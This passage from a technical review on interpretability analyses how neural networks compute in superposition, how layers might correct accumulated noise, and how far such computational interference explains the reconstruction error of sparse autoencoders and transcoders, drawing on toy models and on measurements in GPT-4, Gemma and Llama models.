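2. Each neuron adds up the readings of its features with those signs. Without noise, the sum would be a whole number, usually 0 and sometimes 1 or −1.
3. A staircase function, built from eight ReLUs, moves any sum within a third of a whole number between −2 and 2 to that number.
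4. The pattern of signs over a feature's neurons becomes its new direction.

If a neuron reads 200 features and one of them is active with a plus sign, its sum might be 1.14, and the staircase returns 1. The output is then a sum of the active features' patterns, without the incoming noise. This noise removal fails if the errors at a neuron add up to more than a third. It also fails if three active features share a neuron with the same sign, since the staircase stops at 2, but Hänni and colleagues prove that such collisions are rare enough not to matter.

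Their Lemma 7 shows that this works for up to about $n^{1.5}$ features if the incoming reading errors are at most about $1/\sqrt{n}$, ignoring logarithms. The layer returns the same features with smaller errors. The network in Theorem 8 alternates these layers with AND layers. With $2L$ layers and a width of about $F^{2/3}k^2$, it can compute a logical circuit of depth $L$ on $F$ features, for all but a negligible fraction of the inputs that keep the circuit's layers sparse.

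The exponent of 1.5 comes from the staircase's tolerance, as *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) also notes. With few active features, each neuron sums about $F/\sqrt{n}$ readings, each with a random-sign error of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. The total error is about $\sqrt{F}/n^{3/4}$, which stays below a third only if $F$ is at most on the order of $n^{1.5}$.

The constants matter a lot at realistic sizes. Suppose we want a third to be four standard deviations of the total error, so that about one neuron in 16,000 goes wrong. The limit is then $F < n^{1.5}/(144\sqrt{k})$, and $F$ can exceed $n$ only when $n$ is above about 20,700 for one active feature, or about 415,000 for 20. (These figures are not in the paper.) Trained networks could settle for partial correction or protect only the important features, so the theorem doesn't rule out error correction in language models. But it gives little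 reason to expect this form of correction in a space of a few thousand dimensions.

### Correcting errors in a network that keeps its old activation

In Hänni and colleagues' networks, each layer replaces the previous activation. Error correction helps a dictionary in these networks because the corrected activation is almost exactly a sparse sum of feature directions.

Transformers have residual connections, so a layer can only add to the running total. The following step is not in Hänni and colleagues' paper. Let the incoming activation be $x = \Phi b + \eta$. After a layer writes $y$, the total is $\Phi b + \eta + y$. To leave a clean $\Phi b$ behind, the layer has to write

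$$y \approx -\eta .$$

This noise-cancelling term is a sum over all 100,000 features with tiny coefficients, so a dictionary trained on the layer's output has to reconstruct something that no small set of feature directions can express. In the worked example, a dictionary with 20 active latents would leave more than 80% of the term unreconstructed. If the same layer also wrote five new features at strength 1, its output would have a squared length of about 15, with about 10 coming from the cancelling term.

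Error correction would therefore affect dictionaries differently depending on where they are placed. An SAE on the running total should do better after a correcting layer than before it. An SAE on the layer's output and a transcoder should both do badly, even though the layer is useful.

This argument applies only if the network removes the noise from the running total, and the network has at least two alternatives. It can leave the noise in place and let each later layer filter what it reads, or it can write the clean features a second time. In the second case, the total becomes $2\Phi b + \eta$, the signal's squared length rises from 20 to 80, and the noise's share of the total squared length falls from a third to a ninth. Most transformers rescale the activation before each layer reads it, so this helps later layers in much the same way as cancelling the noise would. The output of the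 layer that writes the second copy is a sparse sum that a dictionary can rebuild.

Cancelling the noise also takes up neurons, because the layer has to output $-\eta = \Phi b - x$. It must compute which features are present and also subtract its whole input, which means copying a dense vector. A transcoder with an added linear path from input to output might be able to represent this cancelling term, using its latents for $\Phi b$ and the linear path for $-x$.

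#### Signs of correction in language models

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested whether language models respond to disturbances as error correction predicts. They pushed activations in various directions and modelled the effect as depending on

$$\Big(\sum_i |c_i|^p\Big)^{1/p},$$

where $c_i$ is the component of the push along feature $i$. With $p = 2$, a push of length 1 along one feature counts the same as a push of length 1 spread evenly over four, at 0.5 each. With $p = 4$, the sum is 1 for the first push and 0.25 for the second, so the model largely ignores small disturbances spread over many features. A response with $p = 2$ also cannot favour more directions than the space has dimensions, which a network in superposition would need to do.

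The measured $p$ was greater than 2 for SAE decoder directions, for directions that contrast pairs of inputs, and for directions from MELBO, a method that searches for perturbations with large effects on later layers. It was about 2 for random directions and for the directions of greatest variance. The method for measuring $p$ also recovered $p > 2$ in a toy model with known features and error correction.

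This is evidence that later layers filter small errors, which all three strategies would involve. It doesn't show that any layer writes $-\eta$. *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* leaves open whether trained networks with several layers develop anything like the error-correction layers.

### Whole circuits in superposition

The AND construction covers only logical functions of features that are 0 or 1. A more general framework, first sketched in 2024 and corrected in 2025, fits many small networks, called circuits, into one large network. Each of the $T$ circuits has $w$ neurons per layer, and the large network has $W$ neurons per layer, fewer than $Tw$. At most $z$ circuits are in use on any input. Each circuit neuron is copied into several neurons of the large network, and averaging the copies recovers its value.

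The 2024 version calculated the noise in a single layer correctly but made a mistake about how noise passes from one layer to the next. In its construction, errors grow too fast over several layers. The corrected version follows the noise in two steps:

- Active circuits spill into inactive circuits that share neurons with them. This gives each inactive circuit a false reading of about $\sqrt{zw/W}$.
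- The weights of an inactive circuit remain in the network while the circuit is idle. In the next layer, these weights turn the false readings into noise on neurons that active circuits use. All $T$ circuits can contribute, which multiplies the noise by about $\sqrt{Tw/W}$.

The second step produces the largest error. This error can only occur from the second layer on, because the input to the first layer can be arranged to put each circuit's data where it is needed. Toy models with a single computing layer therefore miss the main source of noise.

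Ignoring constant factors, the typical errors in layer $l \geq 2$ are

$$\text{inactive circuits: } \sqrt{\frac{zw}{W}}, \qquad \text{active circuits: } \sqrt{(l-1)\,\frac{z\,T\,w^2}{W^2}} .$$

The error on inactive circuits doesn't accumulate, and the error on active circuits grows only with the square root of depth. Without suppression, errors would grow by a factor of $\sqrt{Tw/W}$ in every layer, which is the square root of the factor $F/n$ found above.

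These formulas require that few circuits are active at once and that each inactive circuit keeps all its neurons at zero even when its input contains a little noise. The flat part of the ReLU then blocks noise at every neuron that no active circuit is using. Active circuits must also not amplify the errors they receive. The framework always needed this last condition, but only a later test of it, *rotations in superposition*, stated it explicitly.

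Under these conditions, the large network can hold up to about $W^2/(z^2w^2)$ circuits, ignoring logarithmic factors, while keeping every circuit accurate on every input. Capacity thus grows with the number of weights. Adler and Shavit reach a similar conclusion by proving that computing $F$ features takes at least on the order of $F \log F$ parameters.

In this framework, the network is a plain stack of layers without residual connections. Each layer suppresses noise inside its own nonlinearity, and none writes a noise-cancelling term. A version with residual connections is possible, but its circuits must be arranged differently to contain the errors.

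#### A test with hand-coded weights

*rotations in superposition* tested the framework in a network of 1,000 neurons per layer with 557 circuits of four neurons each. Without superposition, only 250 would fit. Each circuit rotated its own two-dimensional vector by a fixed angle in every layer if it was switched on, and returned zero otherwise. Two of its four neurons stored the on-switch and together formed a step that turned any value below 0.25 into 0 and any value above 0.75 into 1, because a single ReLU would have doubled small errors in each layer.

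With one circuit active, the average circuit did better than a constant guess for the first four of five rotations, and with more active, for the first three. Every one of the 557 circuits beat the guess for two rotations with one circuit active, but for only one rotation with two active. With three active, at least one circuit failed on the first rotation.

The formulas predicted the errors well while they were small, but the errors then grew faster than predicted, in what the post calls a "seizure". Noise became large enough to switch on neurons that should have been off, and these let through more noise, which switched on more neurons. The seizure began with the on-switches of inactive circuits and spread.

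In the discussion below the post, one of its authors gave the working range as $T(w/W)^2 < 0.004$. For 1,000 neurons and circuits of width four, that allows 250 circuits, the same number that fits without superposition. If the same limit held for 10,000 neurons, it would allow 25,000 circuits, ten times as many as fit without superposition. So the test shows that noise severely constrains small networks, but not that large networks can't benefit from superposition.

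The post also gives reasons to doubt that language models come close to the theoretical capacity. One author reported that early attempts to split the weights of GPT-2 Small into independent parts rarely produced more parts than a layer has neurons. Memorised facts may not need separate circuits either, since every lookup that ends in "Paris" could share the same neurons. If real models have few independent circuits, $Tw/W$ is not much above 1 and there is much less noise to explain their reconstruction error.

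### Computing in superposition with no noise

The strongest argument against treating such noise as inevitable came from a commenter in the same discussion, who presented a construction that holds about $W^2/w^2$ circuits with no error, as long as exactly one circuit is active at a time.

The construction divides each layer into $W/w$ blocks of $w$ neurons and assigns each circuit an ordered pair of blocks, $i$ and $j$. The input places the circuit's data in block $i$, along with a code for each of the two blocks. The code for $j$ applies a large negative bias to every other block in the next layer, so only block $j$ can switch on. The weights from block $i$ to block $j$ serve this circuit alone, so they can take whatever values the circuit requires. The code for $i$ supplies the bias the circuit needs in block $j$. The next layer sends the result back from $j$ to $i$ in the same way, and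 the data keeps moving between the two blocks until the circuit is finished. Loading and unloading the data takes two extra layers.

A test of one such layer ran 16,384 random circuits of width eight on 1,024 neurons, plus 256 for the codes. Without sharing neurons, these circuits would need 131,072. At any point, at most ten neurons are active, eight for the data and two for the codes. A dictionary made of the neurons themselves would reconstruct every activation exactly with an L0 of at most ten.

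The construction works because only one circuit runs at a time. Several circuits could run at once if the layer were split into $z$ sections, each able to run any one circuit. Each section would have $W/z$ neurons and hold $W^2/(z^2w^2)$ circuits, the same capacity as the noisy framework, ignoring logarithms. But something would have to place each active circuit's data and codes in its own section. The input to this construction specifies which circuit to run, whereas a language model presumably has to work that out as it goes, from features that may already be noisy.

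It is unclear how much that matters. The commenter pointed out that language models do seem to compute some switches early, such as features for whether the model recognises a name, which control whether the model looks up facts about that name. A co-author of the post replied that the circuits in a network's later layers will probably depend on what its earlier layers compute.

Giving every function its own neuron is another way to avoid noise. Li and colleagues show that, with suitable thresholds, this method computes every pairwise AND correctly with high probability once the stored vector has enough dimensions. For 20 active features out of 100,000, their leading-order formula gives about 2,900 dimensions, but the method needs a separate threshold unit for each of the five billion pairs.

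Computing many things at once with shared neurons probably produces noise, but superposition doesn't make noise necessary. A network that runs few circuits at a time, or that determines early which ones are needed, could keep its activations close to sparse sums.

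## What small networks with known answers show

The noise estimates so far came from networks that people designed, and training might find an arrangement with less noise or more. Researchers can't check this directly in a language model because they don't know its true features. In a small network with an artificial task, they choose the features and can compare the network's output with the right answer.

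### A network that profited from its noisy labels

In 2025, Braun and colleagues introduced a toy model in which training seemed to produce computation in superposition. The model had 50 ReLU neurons and 100 input features, each rarely active and with values between −1 and 1. The task was to output $x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ for every feature. A residual connection supplied the $x$, so the neurons only had to compute the 100 ReLUs. A network that uses each neuron for one feature and ignores the other 50 has a mean squared error of 0.083 per active feature. The trained network reached about 0.06 and treated all the features alike.

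Later that year, Bhagat and colleagues traced this advantage to the labels. The model stored its features as random directions in 1,000 dimensions and read its outputs by taking dot products with the same directions. If the rows of a matrix $R$ hold these directions, the residual connection returns $RR^\top x$ instead of $x$. Each active feature then adds read-off interference to every other output, typically about 3% of its own strength. To hit the target, the neurons had to produce

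$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + Mx, \qquad M = I - RR^\top .$$

Bhagat and colleagues trained the neurons directly on this target and varied $M$. With $M = 0$, the network did no better than a simple baseline that ignores half the features. With a random $M$, the loss fell almost linearly as the entries of $M$ grew, until they became too large. Braun and colleagues had suspected that the residual connection only helped training find a good solution. To test this, Bhagat and colleagues trained a network with $M$ and then continued training on clean labels. The loss immediately jumped to the baseline's level or higher.

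The mixing term makes the target more complicated but easier to fit. When two features share a neuron, each leaks into the other's output. With clean labels, this leakage only adds error. With the mixing term, the label for one feature includes a small multiple of the other, so the leakage partly matches the label wherever that multiple is positive. Features seem to share neurons where this helps, since the products of the network's input and output weights correlate strongly with the entries of $M$. Bhagat and colleagues didn't fully work out the mechanism, but they showed that the model is not good evidence for computation in superposition.

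The model does provide a trained example of a noise-cancelling term, since $Mx$ removes interference left by the embedding. A dictionary could easily represent this term because the interference is linear in the features. When one positive feature is active, the correction is a fixed vector scaled by the feature's strength, and a transcoder could include that vector in the direction of the feature's latent.

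### Superposition under a different loss

Bushnaq suggested that squared error was the wrong training loss, because computation in superposition produces small errors in many outputs. Under squared error, one output that is wrong by 1 adds as much to the loss as 100 outputs that are each wrong by 0.1. If the loss uses the fourth power of the error instead, the one output adds 100 times as much as the other 100 combined.

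*Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* reports the effect of this change on a network that again has 100 features and 50 neurons, with each feature active on 2% of inputs. There is no residual connection, so $M = 0$ and any gain has to come from sharing neurons. When trained with squared error, the network still computes half the features and ignores the rest. When trained with the fourth power of the error, it computes all 100 about equally well, and its loss is about 26 times lower than that of the best baseline without superposition. Every other exponent tested above 2 had the same effect.

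The paper also explains most of the mechanism. Each feature has a codeword of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. Moving one feature's activation values to the neurons of another codeword of the same length always makes the other feature the network's strongest output. The output weights are almost exactly a scaled copy of the input weights' pseudoinverse, the matrix that comes closest to undoing them. When a feature is active alone, the network outputs only about 0.81 times the right value. The paper attributes this shrinkage to interference, because shrinking the outputs also reduces leakage into the outputs of absent features.

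The total leakage can be estimated from the pseudoinverse, although the paper doesn't do so. Let $W$ be the input weights and $W^+$ their pseudoinverse. When feature $j$ is active alone at strength 1, the output is approximately $c\,Pe_j$, where $e_j$ is the input vector, $c$ is a scale factor and $P = W^+W$ projects the 100 input dimensions onto 50. The diagonal entries of $P$ average 50/100 = 0.5, and the squared length of $Pe_j$ equals the diagonal entry $P_{jj}$. On average, the squared size is therefore about $0.25c^2$ for the correct output and the same for the other 99 outputs combined. At a slope of 0.81, $0.25c^2$ is about 0.66, which gives a root-mean-square leakage of roughly 0.08 per absent feature.

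Half of the output's squared length is therefore interference. The total squared error is about 0.69, higher than the average of 0.5 for a network that ignores half the features, which would explain why training with squared error doesn't find this solution. The paper compares each feature's error only on inputs where that feature is positive, so the comparison mostly leaves out this leakage, which the fourth-power loss does count.

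A dictionary wouldn't necessarily leave this half as error, because the leakage is the same vector whenever feature $j$ is active alone. An SAE trained on the output could learn the signal and leakage together as one latent. It would then have almost no reconstruction error on such inputs, but the latent's direction would be about 45 degrees from the feature's own output.

The network has only one layer of neurons, so it can't show noise building up with depth or whether training would produce error-correction layers. The evidence is also weaker when the input itself is in superposition. The variation in error between features was about seven times larger when the 100 features were embedded in 50 dimensions than in 1,000, though still far smaller than in the network trained with squared error.

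### A dense solution to the AND task

Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a network to compute the AND of every pair of inputs, a task that Hänni and colleagues had solved by hand. The network had 100 inputs, exactly three of them active at a time, and usually 1,000 ReLU neurons, followed by a linear read-out for each pair. The loss was a root-mean-square error, weighted so that pairs with zero, one and two active inputs counted equally. Training also used weight decay to penalise large weights.

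The network learned a different circuit from the one Hänni and colleagues designed. In their layer, most weights are zero, but here every neuron has a nonzero weight on every input. Each neuron uses only two weight values, typically about 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest, in no apparent order. For any two inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four groups according to their weights on those inputs. The table gives each group's output with a bias of 0.05 and no other active inputs. The last column adds the outputs of the two groups whose weights are equal, subtracts those of the two groups whose weights differ, and multiplies the result by 4.

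| Active inputs | Weights 0.1 and 0.1 | Weights 0.1 and −0.25 | Weights −0.25 and 0.1 | Weights −0.25 and −0.25 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A third active input shifts each neuron's input by 0.1 or −0.25, which is as large as the differences in the table. The read-out gives a usable answer only because it averages over hundreds of neurons.

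Newgas estimates that the variance of a reading is on the order of $s^2/d$ for the dense circuit, with $s$ active inputs and $d$ neurons, and about $s/(\sqrt{d}\,\log^2 m)$ for the sparse design with $m$ inputs. The dense circuit should have lower variance when $s$ is below $\sqrt{d}/\log^2 m$. With natural logarithms and constants of 1, that limit is about 1.5 in the trained network, which had three active inputs, so the formula doesn't explain why training produced the dense circuit. Weight decay may matter more, since it favours spreading a computation over many small weights. Training didn't separate the ANDs even when the network had one neuron for every pair of inputs.

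The table's weights also allow an estimate of what a dictionary would leave out (again, not from the paper). With three active inputs, a neuron outputs 0.35 if all three have the weight 0.1. If one of them has the weight −0.25, the sum is exactly 0, and with more it is negative. About 42% of the neurons therefore output 0.35 and the rest output nothing. Over many inputs, the variance of the activations splits as follows:

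- 73% depends on one active input at a time.
- 24% depends on pairs of active inputs.
- 3% depends on all three together.

An SAE with one latent per input and an L0 of 3 would therefore have an FVU of about 27%. Nine tenths of this error would be the pair terms, which the read-out uses to compute the ANDs. Adding 4,950 latents for the pairs would lower the FVU to about 3% and raise the L0 to 6. Dismissing the smaller dictionary's error as interference would discard the result of this network's computation.

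### Predicted and measured noise

The hand-coded network of rotating circuits described in the previous section failed sooner when more circuits were active. The way its circuits share neurons helps to explain why. Each circuit neuron has copies on six of the network's neurons, and any two circuits share at most one of the six.

When one circuit is active, each of the other 556 has about a 13% chance of sharing a neuron with it, so about 74 inactive circuits receive a false reading of 1/6 on the switch that turns them on. The switch filters out readings below 0.25, so it removes these. When two circuits are active, about ten inactive circuits overlap with both and read 1/3, which the switch lets through. This count is only a rough guide, because each neuron serves about 13 circuits and small false readings can also add up on it. But it fits the finding that a second active circuit cut the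 number of rotations that worked in every circuit from two to one.

The error formulas hold only while $T(w/W)^2$ is below 0.004, and here it is 557 × (4/1,000)² = 0.0089. They still predicted the first layer's noise well when one circuit was active, but their predictions were often too low for later layers and when more circuits were active. The theory therefore underestimates computational noise near a network's capacity.

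#### Irregular weights in a denoising network

In 2026, one of Hänni's co-authors trained a network with a hidden layer of 1,024 neurons to remove noise from a sparse input. The input had 3,072 entries, two or three of which were 1 and the rest 0, plus a little random noise. He used effectively unlimited data and adjusted the squared error so that always returning zero was not the best answer. For comparison, he trained a second network with the same number of weights but a hidden layer wider than the input, so that it didn't need superposition.

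In the second network, the input and output weights settled on five values. In the network with superposition, the weights also formed clusters, but they were scattered within each cluster, apparently at random. The proposed explanation is that 3,072 directions can't all be orthogonal in 1,024 dimensions, and no orderly arrangement is clearly better than a random one. Each feature ends up with its own set of overlaps, and the weights shift slightly to compensate. Physicists call this frustration. A theoretical model predicts Gaussian (bell-shaped) scatter, which roughly matches the central cluster but not the outer ones.

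This experiment measured weights, not the interference in the output, so it doesn't show how much error a dictionary would leave. It suggests that the unwanted terms have no simple pattern that a few latents could capture, even when the task is perfectly regular. The scatter is fixed once training ends, so a wide enough dictionary could still memorise the unwanted terms.

### When interference helps

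The tasks so far choose their active features roughly independently, which is unlike real text. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) used real word statistics instead in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia text, leaving out common function words such as prepositions, and recorded which of them appeared in each block of 20 lines or paragraphs. They then trained an autoencoder with squared error to compress these lists into fewer dimensions, up to about 1,000 in the main experiments, and recover them with a linear map followed by a ReLU.

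Suppose two words always appear together and share a single dimension. If both have a direction of length 1/√2 (about 0.71), each word contributes 0.5 to its own reading and 0.5 to the other's, so both readings are 1. Here, removing the interference would make the reconstruction worse.

Prieto and colleagues found the same effect in real text. When the input was only the word "Beatles", the autoencoder recovered almost nothing. In ordinary text it recovered more than half of the word's variance, because other words in the passage contributed to the reconstruction. This interference improved the reconstruction in 81% of the validation samples that contained "Beatles". When those words appeared without "Beatles", a negative bias and the ReLU suppressed the false signal. "December" similarly helped to reconstruct "Christmas".

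This arrangement was more common when the autoencoder had few dimensions or when training used weight decay, because it needs smaller weights than giving every word its own direction. The arrangement was not universal. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words reasonably well, but another 4,073 words needed a nonlinear decoder.

These results weaken the assumption in the previous section's noise estimates that reading errors have unrelated signs and mostly average out. If features are correlated, a layer will make false readings of many related features at once, and these readings will tend to point in the same direction as the signal. The noise could then be larger but easier for a dictionary to capture, since a latent for the general topic could represent much of it. That is a guess, because the autoencoder only stores words and doesn't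 compute anything with them. The experiment shows how read-off interference can help, but it doesn't measure the computational interference that a layer would add.

### Dictionaries trained on known features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, trained SAEs on artificial activations with known features. Each activation was an exact sum of the active feature directions, so the data contained no computational interference. The main experiment used 50 orthogonal features in 100 dimensions, with 11 features active on average.

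An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the right features. An SAE with an L0 of 5 learned mixtures of correlated features and had a mean squared error of 2.73. A dictionary with the true directions had an error of 4.88 at the same L0, so training favoured the wrong dictionary. Since the data contained no noise, all of the error came from allowing too few active latents.

One of their examples shows why. Suppose a feature is active alone on 40% of inputs and together with a second, orthogonal feature on another 40%. Each feature has strength 1 whenever it is active, and the SAE may use only one latent. If the latent points along the first feature, the average squared error is 0.4. If it turns about 32 degrees towards the second feature, the error falls to about 0.15.

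Chanin and Garriga-Alonso repeated the experiments with overlapping directions, which they call superposition noise. When they put the 50 features into 40 dimensions, the latents still overlapped least with one another when the L0 was roughly right, the same sign they use to recognise a good L0 in language models. They also ran a smaller test with five features, two of them active on average. At an L0 of 1.8, an SAE trained on orthogonal features still learned recognisable latents, but one trained on overlapping features broke down. At 1.9, the SAE trained on overlapping features mixed correlated features much as in the experiments without overlap, with somewhat noisier results. In these tests, they compared the learned directions with the true ones but did not report how much reconstruction error the overlap caused.

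The direct test would be to train an SAE or transcoder on a network that computes in superposition and compare the reconstruction error with the network's known interference. None of the studies described here does this. *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* proposes its network as a test case with a known answer for interpretability methods, and Prieto and colleagues suggest their word data as a benchmark for SAEs.

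The weights reported for the network trained on the fourth power can be used to predict roughly how well an SAE would reconstruct the activations of its 50 neurons. Suppose the SAE has one latent for each of the 100 features. When two positive features are active, the neurons output almost exactly the sum of their patterns, so the error is tiny. The error is larger when a positive and a negative feature that share a neuron are both active. With strengths of 0.8 and −0.5, the shared neuron outputs about 0.10, but the latent for the positive feature predicts 0.27.

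Such collisions would leave about 5% of the activations' squared length unexplained. Weak activity that negative inputs cause in neurons outside their own codewords would add about 3%, most of which a few extra latents could capture. The collisions are much harder to remove, because the SAE would need roughly one extra latent for each of the 5,400 or so pairs of a positive and a negative feature that share a neuron.

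## Measurements of reconstruction error in language models

The true features of a language model are unknown, so researchers cannot check a dictionary against them. They have instead measured how fast the reconstruction error shrinks as dictionaries grow and how much of it simple formulas can predict.

### A floor under the error curve

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs on models of the GPT-4 family, at a layer five sixths of the way through the network. They trained the SAEs close to convergence and asked how the error depends on the number of latents $n$ and the number of active latents $k$. A power law, in which each doubling of the width removes the same percentage of the error, fitted much better once they added a term that doesn't depend on width:

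$$\mathrm{FVU}(n,k) = e^{-0.50}\,k^{0.26}\,n^{-(0.017+0.042\ln k)} \;+\; e^{-1.32}\,k^{-0.085}.$$

The last term is the error floor, which under the formula is an FVU of about 0.19 at $k$ = 50. With 131,072 latents the total FVU is about 0.39, so the floor is half of it. With 16 million latents the total is about 0.27, and the floor is 70% of it. Halving the part above the floor takes about 46 times as many latents. Increasing the number of active latents from 32 to 128 lowers the floor only from 0.20 to 0.18.

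Gao and colleagues hadn't expected the error to have a floor. They suggested that activations contain other kinds of structure besides sparse features, with unstructured noise as the extreme case, and trained SAEs on Gaussian noise in 768 dimensions. As Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Geometric Wall*, the error fell as a power of the number of latents with an exponent of only 0.04, compared with about 0.26 for activations of similar size from GPT-2 Small. Halving the error takes about 14 times as many latents at an exponent of 0.26 and more than 30 million times as many at 0.04. A mixture of features and noise would therefore give a curve that falls and then flattens.

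Gao and colleagues call the floor "irreducible loss", but they also point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct any activation with a single active latent, by having latents everywhere. Covering a $d$-dimensional cloud of activations this way with $n$ latents lowers the squared error roughly as $n^{-2/d}$, so halving the error takes $2^{d/2}$ times as many latents. That is 32 times as many for 10 dimensions and $2^{1000}$ times as many for noise that fills 2,000 dimensions, so in practice a floor is an error that falls too slowly to observe.

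### Splitting the error with a linear map

Engels and colleagues studied what makes up the error under the curve. They used public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and 9B (Gemma Scope) and for Llama 3.1 8B (Llama Scope). They ran the models on 300 texts of 1,024 tokens and dropped the first 200 tokens of each, because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. They fitted their regressions on 150,000 of the remaining 247,000 or so activations and evaluated them on the rest.

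One regression predicts the size of the error by fitting a single vector $a$ so that $a \cdot x$ is close to $\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2$. Engels and colleagues report an R² (the share of the variance that a prediction explains) between 70% and 95%, although the prediction is poor in the first few layers and worsens sharply in the last few. Other predictors, such as the length of the activation, the number of active latents or the model's own loss on the token, were clearly less accurate. The identity of the token was a better predictor only in the first few layers.

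Another regression predicts the whole error vector. It looks for a matrix $A$ that minimises the total of

$$\lVert A x - (x - \hat{x}) \rVert^2 .$$

Here the R² ranged from 15% to 72%, and it fell as SAEs became wider or allowed more active latents. Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% too short, but $A$ does more than correct their length. If it only did that, $Ax$ would point almost exactly along $x$, but the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.5.

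The regression splits the error into a linear part, $Ax$, and a nonlinear part, the remainder. The nonlinear FVU is the share of the activations' variance that remains unexplained after adding $Ax$ to the reconstruction. If an SAE has an FVU of 20% and $Ax$ explains half of the error's variance, the nonlinear FVU is 10%.

In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the nonlinear FVU stayed roughly constant as SAE width grew by more than an order of magnitude at a fixed L0, and only the linear part shrank. Tokens that a small SAE reconstructed badly were ones that larger SAEs also reconstructed badly, and the nonlinear part of each token's error stayed about the same size as width grew. In the other two layers that Engels and colleagues checked in each model, the nonlinear FVU fell somewhat with width, though those layers have few SAEs to compare.

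#### Do the parts differ in kind?

Engels and colleagues took an SAE with 16,000 latents and an L0 of about 60, whose error split into roughly equal linear and nonlinear parts, and trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE trained on the linear part had an FVU of about 0.54, and the one trained on the nonlinear part had an FVU of about 0.59. A language model then wrote an explanation for each of 1,000 latents from each new SAE and used it to predict where the latent activates. The predictions were about five percentage points better for the linear part.

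The differences are in the direction expected if the linear part contains more missing features, but they are small. Neither part looks much like a sparse sum, since the new SAEs explained no more than half of either.

Replacing the encoder with gradient pursuit, the search procedure mentioned earlier, reduced the total FVU by 3 to 5%, but almost none of that reduction came from the nonlinear part. Gradient pursuit greedily picks latents for each activation from the frozen dictionary, using as many as the original encoder did. A weak encoder therefore probably doesn't cause the nonlinear part, unless gradient pursuit also chooses latents that are far from the best ones. The nonlinear part could still come from slightly wrong dictionary directions, which no encoder can repair.

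Engels and colleagues also tried to predict the error from earlier parts of the model. The activation they studied is the sum of the previous layer's activation and the outputs of one attention block and one MLP layer. They regressed the error separately on the SAE reconstruction of each of these three pieces. A single piece explained 6 to 10% of the whole error and 4 to 14% of the nonlinear part. (The SAE's own reconstruction explained 50% of the nonlinear part, but this is partly expected, because the nonlinear part is a function of that reconstruction.) The low percentages are little evidence for or against computational interference, because a linear regression on cleaned-up inputs would mostly miss noise that a layer creates by passing false readings through its neurons.

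### A model of the error and its test

To explain these results, Engels and colleagues turn to the decomposition of the error described earlier. An SAE with $m$ latents learns imperfect copies of the $m$ most common features, with strengths $\hat{b}_i$ and directions $\hat{\phi}_i$. Its error is then

$$x - \hat{x} = \mathrm{Dense}(x) + \sum_{i \le m} \big(b_i\phi_i - \hat{b}_i\hat{\phi}_i\big) + \sum_{i > m} b_i\phi_i .$$

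The middle sum is the error that the SAE introduces, and the last sum contains the missing features.

#### Why the size of the error is predictable

Missing features would make the size of the error easy to predict. Suppose two features at right angles are either on or off, with strengths 3 and 2 when on, and take $a$ = (3, 2). If both are on, $x$ = (3, 2) and $a \cdot x$ = 13, which is exactly the squared length of $x$. If only the first is on, both numbers are 9. With overlapping directions or varying strengths, the prediction is less exact. For strengths that follow a Poisson distribution with mean 1, the correlation is about 0.90. (The paper gives 0.73, but its own formula yields 0.90.)

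Engels and colleagues take the high R² as a sign that the error is mostly features the SAE hasn't learned yet. Computational interference could also produce a high R², because the leftover in the AND layer grew quickly with the number of features present, and a linear function of the activation can estimate how many are present. The norm test is therefore better at ruling out noise of constant size than noise that grows with activity.

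#### The synthetic test

Engels and colleagues hypothesise that the linear part of the error consists mostly of missing features and the dense remainder, and the nonlinear part mostly of introduced error. To test this, they needed activations with known ingredients. They used an SAE's own reconstructions as artificial activations, since these are exact sparse sums of known directions, and then passed them through the same SAE again. They simulated each source of error separately:

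- For missing features, they switched off some of the SAE's latents.
- For the dense remainder, they added Gaussian noise to the artificial activations.
- For introduced error, they added Gaussian noise to the SAE's output.

As hoped, the estimates largely separated the two sources of noise. The estimated dense remainder had a correlation of 0.98 with the noise added to the activations and 0.10 with the noise added to the output. For the estimated introduced error, these correlations were 0.14 and 0.90.

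The test failed on synthetic activations built from random directions. Each activation was the sum of about 100 vectors from a set of 100,000 random vectors in 4,000 dimensions, some much more common than others. Masking some of the vectors simulated missing features, and no noise was added. The variance explained by the reconstruction plus the linear map should therefore have stayed flat, but it dipped as more vectors were masked and rose again when most of them were.

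A short calculation, which is not in the paper, reproduces this dip. Consider one direction of the activation space, and suppose an error term has variance $E$ along it while everything else in the activation has variance $S$. If the two are unrelated, the best linear prediction of the error term from their sum explains a share

$$\frac{E}{S+E}$$

of the error term's variance. With random vectors, the missing features take up about the same share $f$ of the variance in every direction. The linear map therefore explains a share $f$ of the error and leaves $f(1-f)$ of the activations' variance unexplained. This is zero when nothing is missing, rises to a quarter when half the variance is missing, and returns to zero when everything is.

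So missing features can produce a large nonlinear error with no dense content and no fault in the SAE. The error can be attributed to the SAE only if most of the missing features overlap little with other features. Engels and colleagues defend their test by noting that other researchers also found random vectors to be a poor stand-in for a language model's activations. That is a fair point, but their own stand-in consists of features that an SAE has already learned, and the missing ones may overlap more. The same calculation also predicts that R² falls as dictionaries improve, which is what they measured. It doesn't predict a constant nonlinear FVU, except when the total FVU is close to one half.

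#### Where computational interference would fall

Engels and colleagues attribute nonlinear error mostly to the SAE, although the name could suggest noise from the network's nonlinear layers. In their model, computational interference is part of the dense remainder, and they expect the linear map to recover much of that remainder.

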